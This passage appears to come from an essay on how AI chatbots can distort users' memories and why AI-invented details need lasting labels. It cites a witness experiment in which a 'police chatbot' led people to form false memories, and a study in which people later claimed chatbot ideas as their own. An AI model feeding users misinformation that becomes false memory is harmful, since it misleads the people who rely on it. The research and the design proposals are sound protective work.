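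The same openness may not protect users from harm. In the witness experiment, people formed false memories even though they knew they were talking to an AI. However, Chan and colleagues had introduced it as a police chatbot and hadn't warned them that it might be wrong. They suggest explicit warnings about misinformation as a possible remedy but didn't test them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also call for developers to state the limits of a simulation openly.

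A general warning leaves users to work out which details it applies to. A reader who knew that Renze's 366-day book contained invented scenes still couldn't have picked out the 12 scenes that her audit verified. Labels on individual details, like those that Sun and colleagues recommend, would avoid this problem.

People may forget even a specific label if it appears only once, during the conversation. The participants in *The AI Memory Gap* knew which ideas came from the chatbot when they copied them, but a week later they claimed as their own most of the ideas they had reworded. The software therefore needs to keep the label with the text wherever it saves or exports it, so that when the daughter opens the library story a year later, she can still see that a model invented Mrs Hargreaves.
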